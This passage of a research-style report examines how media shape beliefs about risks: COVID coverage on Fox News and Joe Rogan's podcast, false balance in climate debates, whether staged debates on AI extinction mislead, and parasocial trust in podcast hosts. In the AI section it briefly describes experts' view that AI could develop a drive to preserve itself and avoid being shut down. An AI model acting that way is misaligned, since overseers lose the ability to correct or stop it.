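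Their best argument is the timing. The gap between the two hosts' coverage was widest in mid-February. The gap in viewers' behavior peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths about two weeks after that. A permanent difference between places would not obviously produce this sequence, though it could if it mattered only in the first weeks of an outbreak, for example because the virus reached some kinds of town sooner.

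The size of the effect is also in doubt. The estimates that use the instrument are several times larger than those from direct comparisons. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that viewing figures are imprecise, which would make the direct estimates too small, and that the instrument works best in counties with older residents, who were more likely to die. Both explanations are reasonable, but a hidden flaw in the instrument could produce the same gap. Many counties also had no deaths in late March, so the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, which makes a county's first death look like a very large increase. When they dropped the zeros, the estimates became smaller and the one for cases was no longer statistically reliable.

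Hannity's dismissal probably led some of his viewers to delay precautions, and in an epidemic such delays would be expected to cause deaths. Estimates of the size of the effect, such as "26 percent more deaths," deserve much less confidence.

### Fox News as a whole

Other researchers used differences in channel numbers to estimate the effect of watching Fox News in general. Cable companies give the network different numbers in different places, and people flicking through channels spend more time on those with low numbers. If the numbers are unrelated to how cautious local people are, comparing places with low and high numbers is almost like randomly assigning people to watch more or less Fox News.

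The published version of *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) combined this with location data from about 8 million mobile phones. A 10 percent increase in Fox News viewing reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. The 2020 working paper estimated 1.3 points, which shows how much such estimates can vary with the data and method. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive but weakly suggested a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

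This method cannot separate the effect of what hosts said about the virus from the effect of years of watching a channel that was often hostile to scientific experts. In the working paper, the effect was strongest in late March and April, when the White House was recommending distancing but several Fox hosts still questioned it. That timing makes it less likely that viewers were simply following the president. The effect was also strongest in the most Democratic areas, perhaps because more people there had views that Fox News could still change.

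A third team also used channel numbers. It found that people in areas with more Fox News viewing spent more time away from home, traveled farther and bought fewer masks and cleaning products. It found no reliable effect on infections or deaths, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In the team's separate survey of 1,480 Americans, Hannity's viewers reported much less distancing than people who didn't watch him, while Carlson's viewers did not. This is also only a correlation, but it matches the difference in dates that Bursztyn and colleagues found in a different sample.

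Hannity's program probably did not affect infections by changing how many people stayed at home. Few Americans stayed at home before mid-March, and by then the two hosts largely agreed. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation lean toward Hannity lowered the share of people staying at home by at most 0.8 percentage points. They think handwashing, keeping a distance and avoiding crowds mattered more, but phone data cannot show whether people stood six feet apart.

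### Two guests on Joe Rogan's podcast

On the day of Hannity's remark about Chicago, the comedian Joe Rogan released an interview of about an hour and a half with Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist and director of an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Osterholm said that the virus could kill more than 480,000 Americans within months. Rogan asked a layman's questions and largely accepted the answers. The recorded death toll passed 480,000 in February 2021, later than Osterholm had suggested.

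By the end of 2021, Rogan had become a skeptic of official policy. That spring he had said that a healthy 21-year-old didn't need a coronavirus vaccine. On 31 December, he released a three-hour interview with Robert Malone, a physician who did early research on the technology behind the mRNA vaccines. Malone attacked vaccination policy, said that a "mass formation psychosis" had led the public to accept it, and compared the situation to Germany in the 1920s and 1930s. Rogan again let his guest talk at length and challenged little of what he said.

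Osterholm and Malone both had relevant credentials and a sympathetic host in Rogan, so a listener who judged them only on those grounds would have had little reason to trust one more than the other. But other experts agreed with them to different degrees. Osterholm was somewhat ahead of the authorities, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic the next day. Malone contradicted a large body of evidence that the vaccines prevented severe illness and death.

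Both interviews reached large audiences. The Osterholm video drew millions of views on YouTube. After the Malone interview, about 270 doctors, scientists and others wrote an open letter asking Spotify, which distributed the podcast, to adopt a policy on misinformation. They cited an estimate of 11 million listeners per episode, which is the program's average, not a count for that interview. The musician Neil Young then withdrew his songs in protest, and Spotify announced that it would add advisories to podcast episodes about the virus. Searches for "mass formation psychosis" surged in early January 2022, so the interview and the objections to it clearly drew attention to the phrase.

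No study appears to have estimated how either interview affected listeners' beliefs or behavior. The Osterholm interview would be especially hard to study because, within three days of it, the National Basketball Association suspended its season and the president declared an emergency. Almost everyone became more worried that week, whether or not they listened to Rogan. By the time of the Malone interview, more than 60 percent of Americans were fully vaccinated, and many of the rest had already decided against it. Malone may have strengthened their resolve or discouraged some vaccinated listeners from getting boosters, but there is no good evidence either way. Podcasts are also harder to study than cable television, where economists could use accidental differences in time slots and channel numbers, because a podcast episode has neither and is released everywhere at once.

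### Why a pandemic is an unusual case

The United States had recorded about 30 coronavirus deaths when Hannity spoke on 10 March, and more than 3,800 by the end of the month. Viewers who had believed him could see on the same network that the danger was real, which may be why nearly all of them had changed their behavior by April. His dismissal seems to have delayed their response without causing lasting disbelief. But a delay is dangerous when infections grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, they multiply by about five in a week. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States could have avoided about half of its deaths between mid-March and early May 2020 by imposing distancing measures one week earlier.

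People rarely learn so quickly whether a warning of catastrophe was right. Someone who dismisses a warning about nuclear war may seem right for decades and then have no time to change course. Even during the pandemic, mistakes about vaccines were harder to notice than mistakes about the virus itself. A person who skipped the vaccine after hearing Malone would most likely have survived, and could have taken that as proof that the advice was sound.

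Viewers could also act immediately, without anyone's permission, by washing their hands or canceling a trip. This probably made the hosts' influence on behavior unusually large, and it certainly made that influence easier to measure. Most people who hear a warning about nuclear war can do nothing comparable that evening, which is close to the reason Fiske gave for their inaction. A host could change their beliefs about the risk without changing anything that phone records would show.

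The virus also became a partisan issue within weeks. Bursztyn and colleagues cite several studies that found less distancing in more Republican areas. They also cite one from Brazil, where distancing fell immediately after the president spoke against it, but only in places that supported him. Once people take their view of a threat from their party, a single host is less able to persuade them. Carlson and Hannity diverged just before that happened, when the president's supporters could still hear either view from a host on their own side.

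## What happens to belief when a show stages two sides?

When a program sets one expert against one dissenter, viewers tend to think experts are more divided than they are. This can happen even after viewers hear the true split. The effect on viewers' own beliefs is smaller and less consistent, and telling them how many experts take each side can more than offset it. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously that humans are warming the planet, so a one-against-one debate on that point misleads. AI researchers are much more divided about the risk of human extinction from AI, and whether a debate on that subject misleads viewers depends on the exact claim under debate.

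### Why equal time looks like equal support

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. It can mislead viewers even when nobody on the show says anything untrue, because viewers see one expert for a claim and one against it, and treat the pair as representative of the profession.

A debate with one guest from each side doesn't tell a viewer whether climate scientists are split 50–50 or 97–3, because producers look for one guest from each side and can find them in either case. If a producer instead picked two scientists at random, the chance of getting one from each side would be 50 percent with an even split but only about 6 percent with a 97–3 split (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). A mixed pair would then be evidence of an even split, since it would be more than eight times as likely in that case.

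People often fail to allow for this kind of selection. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, cites an older experiment in which people saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They formed a worse view of prison guards in general, even when they knew the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Viewers of a debate may also reasonably assume that a serious broadcaster wouldn't invite someone whom nearly every expert considers wrong.

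### Climate coverage, then and now

The best-known evidence that journalists presented global warming as a two-sided debate comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004). *Balance as bias* sampled every sixth news story on the subject from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, 636 articles in all. Of the 340 that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to purely natural causes. Another 35 percent reported both views but emphasized the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists thought. About 6 percent emphasized doubts about the human contribution, and 6 percent presented only the human contribution. The coverage did not differ reliably from the scientific position in 1988 and 1989, but it did in every later year.

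The researchers also counted how often newspapers balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for caution. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem but objects to this second count because it treats a political choice as a scientific finding. Scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether governments should respond with compulsory limits also depends on costs and values, and a program can fairly invite two sides to argue about that.

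Newspapers have largely stopped giving equal weight to both sides on what causes global warming. In a 2021 update to earlier work, Maxwell Boykoff and other researchers judged that about 90 percent of articles in 17 newspapers from five countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the science accurately, though some conservative papers did worse. Television coverage has varied by channel. In research from the early 2010s, Fox News was dismissive of climate change much more often than CNN or MSNBC.

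Journalists still give opposing claims equal weight on newer topics. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, reports that journalists often presented the American president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### What balance does in experiments

The communication researchers Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested the effect of presenting two sides, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. For *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012), they randomly gave 320 undergraduates one of four news articles: one with claims for and against a link, one with only the claims for it, one with only the claims against it, and one about something other than health. Students who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, believed that experts were less certain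 too, and were less likely to intend to vaccinate their future children.

A second experiment, with 327 people, helps to explain why. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) found that the balanced article made readers more likely to think medical experts were divided, and that this belief statistically accounted for their lower certainty. This is consistent with readers misjudging the experts first and then adjusting their own view, but the analysis cannot prove that order.

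An obvious remedy is to tell the audience how many experts take each side, and Koehler tested whether that is enough. He showed 402 Americans how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The panel was close to consensus on two of them. For instance, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2 percent disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, the vote was 38 percent to 36. Half of the participants saw only the percentages, while the others also read one short comment from an economist on each side.

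The comments made people perceive less agreement among the economists on the two near-consensus statements but had little effect on the divided ones. People who read the comments were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough on the near-consensus statements to guide government policy, even though they had the exact figures on the same screen and had been told in the instructions that the comments came from one expert on each side.

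Koehler found something similar with film reviews. When he paired the most positive review of each film with the most negative, readers found it harder to tell widely praised films from mediocre ones. The effect size was about 0.3 in two versions of the experiment and about 0.6 in a third, which made people pay attention to each review by having them rate it. He suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort perceptions more than a written comment does. None of his experiments tested that, and none used a scientific topic.

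Presenting both sides doesn't always have this effect. Koehler describes an earlier study in which quoting a dissenting scientist in a newspaper article did not reliably change readers' judgments of how certain the science was. In another, conflicting articles made readers more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about a second.

In three experiments on climate change, the psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian's argument lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a statement of the mainstream view accompanied it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference, so a producer can't count on introducing a guest as "a former television weatherman" to make the audience discount the guest's claims.

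In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), Rapp suggests that viewers may also prefer the more comforting side, and that people who hear a guest dismiss the danger may decide not to worry either. Warnings of catastrophe are especially vulnerable to this, because the person disputing them nearly always has the more pleasant message.

### How far a correction goes

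A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience which view most experts hold. Imundo and Rapp had some participants read one after the contrarian argument. These participants did not lower their estimates of expert agreement, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested giving people information before they saw the two sides. They randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups of a little over 140. Four groups read a mock news article that set mainstream climate scientists against contrarians. Some first read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, some first read how the tobacco industry had staged fake debates to confuse the public, and some first read both. The last two columns show average ratings, where higher means more acceptance or support.

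| What people read | Share of climate scientists they thought agree | Own acceptance of human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Fake-debate explanation, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| 97 percent figure, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

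The balanced article lowered perceived agreement by about 5 points, an effect size of roughly 0.24. People's own acceptance of warming and their support for climate policy also fell, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The article slightly worsened a much larger existing misunderstanding, since even people who read no article put the agreement at 69 percent.

Stating the 97 percent figure did far more than undo the damage, bringing people about two-thirds of the way from 63.5 percent to the true number. Explaining the trick without giving the figure only returned people to where they would have been without the article. Cook and colleagues had no group that read the figure but not the article, so we can't tell how much the debate reduced the figure's effect. Koehler's results suggest that it probably reduced it somewhat.

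Perceived agreement among scientists matters mainly if it changes what people believe and do. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes an experiment with 755 people in which a misleading message about climate change lowered perceived agreement, belief in human-caused warming and concern. The links between these were uneven, and policy support and action are even less directly tied to perceived agreement. A host who correctly states how scientists are divided will probably change what the audience thinks scientists believe much more than how the audience votes.

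### Outnumbering the dissenter

A program could also correct the impression by inviting more guests from the majority. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this on 887 people, mostly students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which a vaccine denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the authorities' honesty. In some versions three scientists faced three deniers, and in others five scientists faced one.

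Outnumbering the other side did not reliably help the scientists in any of the three experiments, whether one of them spoke for the group or all five did. When the researchers asked, about four in five viewers remembered exactly how many guests were on each side, so inattention does not explain the result.

A short warning before the discussion worked better. Some viewers first read a general explanation of false balance, which did not mention whether the program suffered from it. In both experiments that included this warning, it slightly reduced the damage to viewers' willingness to be vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. In one, it also slightly reduced the damage to their general attitude toward vaccination. Answering the denier's arguments helped considerably more in both experiments, but viewers were on average still less willing to be vaccinated after the discussion than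 before it.

Scientists who accept an invitation to such a debate help make the dispute look even. But Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, found across six experiments that leaving a denier unanswered damages the audience's attitudes, so staying away may be worse if the program will go ahead anyway.

### Ninety-seven scientists on a comedy show

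On 11 May 2014 the comedian John Oliver staged an extreme version of this outnumbering on *Last Week Tonight*, his satirical news program on the American channel HBO. He complained that television always showed one person on each side of the climate question, and that the person accepting the science was usually Bill Nye, the former host of a children's science show. Oliver then sat down between Nye and an actor playing a skeptic. He brought on two more skeptics and 96 more scientists "in the interest of mathematical balance," and they filled the stage in lab coats, all talking at once. When the skeptic tried to reply, Oliver shouted, "I can't hear you over the weight of scientific evidence!"

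Brewer and McKnight (2017), in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, randomly assigned people to watch this segment or no climate coverage. Watching it made people more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists do. The effect on beliefs about scientists was stronger among people with little interest in the environment, whom an ordinary news report on climate might never reach. The segment runs less than five minutes and had 6.3 million YouTube views by June 2016.

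It is hard to say which part of the segment worked, because Oliver stated the 97 percent figure, explained why one-against-one debates mislead, ridiculed the skeptic and filled a stage with scientists. The German experiments suggest that the crowd may have mattered least, though they used five against one, a much weaker image than Oliver's 97 against three. Brewer and McKnight did not compare the segment with a plain statement of the same figure, so their experiment can't show whether the comedy helped or hurt.

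A later test raises the possibility that the clip works mainly on people who already agree with Oliver. *The Role of Late-Night Infotainment Comedy in Communicating Climate Change Consensus* compared the climate clip with an Oliver clip about regifting, among 159 Americans. The climate clip appeared to increase liberals' intentions to act and to widen the gap between liberals and conservatives on adapting to climate change, but not the gap on policies to limit warming. With so few participants, any of these results could easily change if the study were repeated.

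### How the BBC changed its rules

The BBC took years to act on similar concerns. In 2011 a review for the BBC Trust, which then governed the broadcaster, found false balance in some of its science coverage. The BBC began running workshops for its journalists, and in 2014 the Trust told the journalists to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make it clear to audiences.

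The debates were still going on in the summer of 2018, when BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate a climate change denier on whether climate change is real. Read refused and attacked the invitation in *The Guardian*. The station broadcast the debate anyway, with a virologist in Read's place.

In new guidance to staff that September, the BBC admitted that it got climate coverage wrong too often. Journalists no longer needed to include outright deniers for the sake of impartiality, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny last Saturday's football score. Skeptics could still take part in some debates, such as how fast and how severe future warming will be, or what governments should do about it. *Boykoff revisited* draws a similar distinction between what scientists have established and what remains open to argument. The BBC still aims for breadth,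 and in 2022 its director of editorial policy said that even people who believe the Earth is flat should expect appropriate representation of their views.

### Is a debate about AI extinction false balance?

AI researchers have reached nothing close to the 97 percent agreement among climate scientists. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

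Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts about the reasoning behind such numbers and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Only 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. While 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so the two camps are less separate than they would appear in a staged debate.

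Neither survey is a precise measure of expert opinion. Only about 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and about 10 percent of those Field contacted. People who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Opinion also changes fast. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047. Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, and AI has advanced a great deal since he collected his.

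A one-against-one debate about AI risk is arguably false balance. If 77 percent of experts think AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a guest who calls the danger imaginary represents a minority but gets half the time. The dissenters may also know less about the arguments. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. Sixty-three percent of the experts surveyed had at most heard of it.

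That last finding could also arise because people who already fear AI are more likely to study the reasons for fearing it, just as people who believe in astrology know more astrological terms. Field's safety researchers, who strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, numbered only about ten, and most came from a fellowship program on AI safety.

When the disagreement is real, however, a broadcaster that showed only one side would mislead people more than one that showed both. Climate scientists can point to measured temperatures and known physics, but a forecast of extinction by machines that don't yet exist depends much more on argument, and well-informed people weigh these arguments differently. In a debate, listeners can also hear each side answer the other's objections, which they can't get from a percentage.

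Both arguments have force because they are about different claims. The table sets three possible motions against the survey results.

| Motion | Expert opinion in the surveys | What an even debate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will probably wipe out humanity" | At least half put the chance at 5 percent or less (Grace and colleagues) | Far more support than the motion has |
| "The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10 percent" | 38 to 51 percent agree, depending on wording (Grace and colleagues) | Roughly the true division |
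| "AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77 percent agree (Field) | Less support than the motion has |

An even debate can therefore exaggerate support for the person giving the warning as well as for the skeptic. The distortion is worse if the producer picks guests for the sharpest contrast. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. Neither is close to the typical expert estimate of 5 percent. Viewers who split the difference between them would arrive at about 50 percent, ten times that estimate.

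A one-on-one debate on whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction misleads the audience when the host lets them think that each guest represents half the field, but it is not false balance in the way that a debate on the reality of climate change is. The climate experiments suggest that hosts could easily remedy this by stating the range of expert estimates before the guests begin. No one appears to have tested this for AI, and the wording would matter more than it does for climate. "Most researchers think extinction is unlikely" and "half of researchers see at least a one-in-20 chance of disaster" both describe the 2023 survey correctly, but would probably leave listeners with quite different levels of concern.

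### The Munk Debate

The best-known staged debate on the subject was held in Toronto on 22 June 2023 by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series that draws large paying audiences. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

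Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards, the split was 64 to 36. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

A change of 3 points could mean that only 3 percent of the audience switched sides, or that 20 percent moved one way and 17 percent the other. Some people may also have voted tactically, since anyone who wants a side to win under this rule has a reason to vote against it in the first poll. The vote also did not measure how large people thought the threat was. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 40 percent to 4 percent could honestly have voted yes both times.

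The vote is also weak evidence about the format because the 67 percent majority may have shrunk a little either because a balanced stage made the question seem more evenly divided or because LeCun and Mitchell had better arguments that night. To separate these explanations, the organizers would have needed a similar audience that heard only Bengio and Tegmark, and another that heard all four speakers after learning how AI researchers are divided.

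## Why do audiences trust hosts, and does that trust pass to guests?

People at the Munk Debate had little reason to care what the moderator thought, but a regular podcast listener may have spent hundreds of hours with the host and feel they know him. People who call podcasts persuasive may mean that listeners trust the host, that his approval makes them trust a guest more, or that this added trust lasts. Surveys suggest that many listeners trust what they hear, and one large experiment suggests that online personalities can slightly change their followers' views. The evidence that trust passes to guests is indirect, and researchers know very little about how long that trust lasts.

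### A one-sided acquaintance

Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, described how radio and television performers speak as if chatting with each person at home. Over time, the audience learns the performer's habits, moods and jokes, though the performer doesn't know that any particular viewer exists. Researchers now call this one-sided sense of knowing a media figure a parasocial relationship. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*, a university reference page, gives the example of a viewer who misses a news anchor during vacations and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's. Horton and Wohl only observed broadcasts, leaving others to test whether such bonds make people easier to persuade.

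Researchers usually measure the bond with a questionnaire. In the best-known one, published by Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell in 1985, people rate how much they agree with statements about a favorite newscaster, such as that the newscaster makes them feel as comfortable as if they were with friends. A person's score is the average of their ratings.

Later researchers distinguished the feeling of taking part in a conversation during a show from the bond that lasts between shows. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, combined 120 sets of results from four decades and found only a moderate correlation between the two. Someone who clicks on a single interview because of the guest can feel drawn into the conversation without any bond with the host. The same analysis found no significant link between parasocial relationships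 and a lack of real social ties, so the bond is not limited to lonely people.

Long podcasts should be very good at creating such bonds. A person who hears one three-hour episode a week spends 156 hours a year with the host, probably more than they spend talking with most of their friends. Because the talk is unscripted, they also hear the host ramble, make mistakes and change the subject, which can make the host seem sincere. Podcasting also increasingly overlaps with video, according to the Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*, so many people now watch the host as well as listen. However, no experiment appears to have tested whether long podcasts create stronger bonds by giving some people three-hour episodes and others short ones.

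### How many people listen, and what they believe

In August 2025, 54 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had listened to a podcast in the previous year, including 67 percent of those under 30 and 33 percent of those 65 or over (Coleman, 2025, *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*). About a third of adults got news from podcasts at least sometimes, up from 22 percent in 2020. Podcasts have also narrowly overtaken talk radio, accounting for 40 percent of Americans' spoken-word listening time against 39 percent for talk radio, according to Edison Research figures in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*.

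*Americans mostly believe news they hear on podcasts* (Axios, 2023) reports a Pew survey in which 87 percent of people who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. But when Pew asked listeners in 2025 whether they trusted podcasts more or less than other sources, the two answers were almost equally common.

| Americans who get news from podcasts | Trust it more than other news | About the same | Less |
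|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23% | 53% | 23% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 31% | 50% | 18% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 15% | 56% | 28% |

These questions were about podcast news in general, and people may trust a favorite host much more. Podnews' *Podcast hosts are your friends* (2026) describes new research in which people trusted podcast hosts more than they trusted the people around them. Podnews covers the podcast industry, which sells advertising partly on the basis of that trust, so the finding needs confirmation from researchers with no financial interest in it.

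Surveys only partly support the idea that podcasts appeal to people because trust in journalism has collapsed. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports results from the Reuters Institute's latest Digital News Report, an annual survey covering many countries. Only 37 percent of people trust the news, the lowest share since 2015, and more people now get online news from social media and video networks than from news organizations' own sites. In the United States, however, trust in national and local news organizations rose over the past year among both parties and all age groups, while trust in social media hardly changed (Eddy, *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, 2026). QOSHE's *Digital News Report 2025 spotlight*, a reprint of an article adapted from the previous year's report, puts the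 weekly audience for news podcasts at only 9 percent across 20 countries. Many people who hear a warning on a podcast will therefore hear it on a comedy or interview show that they chose for reasons other than news.

### What happens when people start following someone

People who have a strong parasocial relationship with a media figure tend to be more persuaded by that figure. Tukachinsky and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two, but influence may not explain all of it. They also found that people form stronger bonds with figures they see as similar to themselves, and a listener who resembles the host may have already agreed with him before hearing the show.

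An experiment can deal with this problem by deciding at random whom people follow. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, did so during the 2024 American election campaign with 4,716 people aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged some of them to follow five new creators, people who had built their audiences by posting videos online. The creators came from one of these groups:

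- progressive creators who mostly posted about subjects such as food, fashion or art, but sometimes explained a policy issue
- progressive creators who mostly covered politics
- creators who almost never touched on politics

Another group followed no one but received similar progressive messages by text and email every two weeks. A control group received nothing.

The main results come from participants who could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' nonpolitical content. They reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator. A typical video lasted about 60 to 90 seconds, so they spent perhaps 10 to 20 minutes watching each creator over four months. A single long-form interview lasts several times as long.

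The table compares each group with the control group. Policy views are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more liberal views. The last column shows how many more people gave to at least one liberal cause when the researchers let them divide $100 among charities. In the control group, 61 percent gave to at least one.

| What people received | Policy views just before the election | Policy views in January | Gave to a liberal cause in January |
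|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical progressive creators | +0.04 | +0.02 | +12 points |
| Political progressive creators | +0.02 | +0.04 | +9 points |
| Nonpolitical creators | −0.07 | +0.07 | +6 points |
| Texts and emails | +0.02 | −0.02 | +5 points |

People who followed progressive creators hardly changed their policy views compared with the control group. Chmel and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with people who followed nonpolitical creators, because that group also spent more time on social media. Relative to that group, both kinds of progressive creator made followers about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal before the election, a small but statistically reliable difference. The difference had disappeared by January, even though the quizzes had continued until late December. Much of the change came from the comparison group, which had moved slightly to the right before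 the election, perhaps because these young and fairly liberal people were seeing more conservative material. So we can't learn much from this result about how quickly a creator's influence wears off.

The donations are better evidence that the messenger matters. Mostly apolitical creators raised giving to liberal causes by about 7 points more than the texts and emails did, although both drew on the same issues. But people also spent more time on the videos than on the messages, and even the nonpolitical creators raised liberal giving by 6 points. Trust in the creator can therefore explain only part of the 12-point increase. The researchers measured donations only once, so they don't know whether the effect was growing or fading.

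About 20 percent of the mostly apolitical creators' videos were broadly political, compared with 77 percent of the political creators' videos. Since the two groups had similar effects overall, each political video from a mostly apolitical creator probably had a larger effect. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed. If the same is true of podcasts, a comedian who rarely discusses catastrophe may be more persuasive, per minute spent on the subject, than a host who discusses little else.

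Following progressive creators did not reliably change which issues people considered most important. Nor did it reliably increase their belief that they could help bring about political change, their trust in institutions and professions, including scientists, or their likelihood of voting or protesting. A trusted personality might similarly persuade listeners that a danger is real without making it a priority for them or moving them to act.

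Some of the researchers managed the program that paid many of the creators for their policy videos, but only the academics had access to the data. The experiment also provides little evidence about podcasts. Participants could ask about two creators who made longer shows, but they weren't paid to watch them. Only 39 percent asked, and few of them watched much.

### When the bond has no effect, or breaks

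*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), a smaller experiment, studied college students for a month and found no such influence on their attitudes. A month may be too short for a bond to form, or the effect may be unreliable. PsyPost's *Can parasocial relationships with reality TV stars impact health and lifestyle behaviors?* (2024) reports that bonds with contestants on *The Biggest Loser*, an American weight-loss competition, also made no significant difference to viewers' exercise habits or their confidence that they could exercise. Exercise takes repeated effort, unlike a donation in a survey, which takes one click and costs the donor nothing.

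Chmel and colleagues think their experiment may understate the influence of creators, because people who choose to follow someone should form stronger bonds than people who are paid to. That is plausible, but long-standing followers may also react badly to a change of subject. Chmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who had long commented frequently on certain Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas war began. A podcaster who turns from joking to discussing human extinction could similarly lose some of the listeners who trusted him most.

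### From the host to the guest

The creators in these experiments spoke for themselves. In an interview, the listener has to go from trusting the host, to believing that the host trusts the guest, to trusting the guest. Balance theory, from psychology, is a simple explanation of why people might do this. People are uncomfortable when someone they like admires someone they distrust, and they can remove the discomfort by thinking better of the person they distrust or worse of the person they like. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that trust will pass to the guest.

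The interviewing experiments support part of this account. Tikochinski and Babad found that hostility hurt the guest only among viewers who saw the interviewer as an authority, as we would expect if those viewers relied on his judgment. But friendliness helped guests much less than hostility hurt them. The politicians who gained from friendly talk shows in Boukes and Boomgaarden's experiments also had a chance to be charming, so their own charm may explain the gain.

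Advertisers rely on a similar transfer of trust when they pay a podcaster to praise a mattress. *Do Influencers Influence?* (Lee, Walter and colleagues) combined 39 experiments with 13,766 participants to compare social media influencers with traditional celebrity endorsers. Unlike a product, a scientist can contradict the host or give a nervous answer, and listeners have hours in which to form their own opinion. The host's approval should therefore matter most at the start of an interview, and for listeners who find the subject too technical to follow.

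Podnews' *Podcast appearances influence voters* (2026) reports that one in four people in an October 2026 survey said a podcast appearance could change how they vote. This offers some support for the idea that trust in a host passes to guests. However, people are poor judges of what would change their minds, and an appearance could change a vote through what the candidate says as well as through the host's approval.

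No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to follow a podcast host and then measured their trust in a guest. Researchers could test whether trust passes from host to guest by playing everyone the same interview and changing only what the host says after the guest leaves. In one version, the host would say that the guest had convinced him, and in the other that he still had doubts. If the host's approval affects trust in the guest, the difference in trust between the two versions should be larger among his regular listeners than among people who don't know him. Asking both groups again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

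### The next guest can borrow it too

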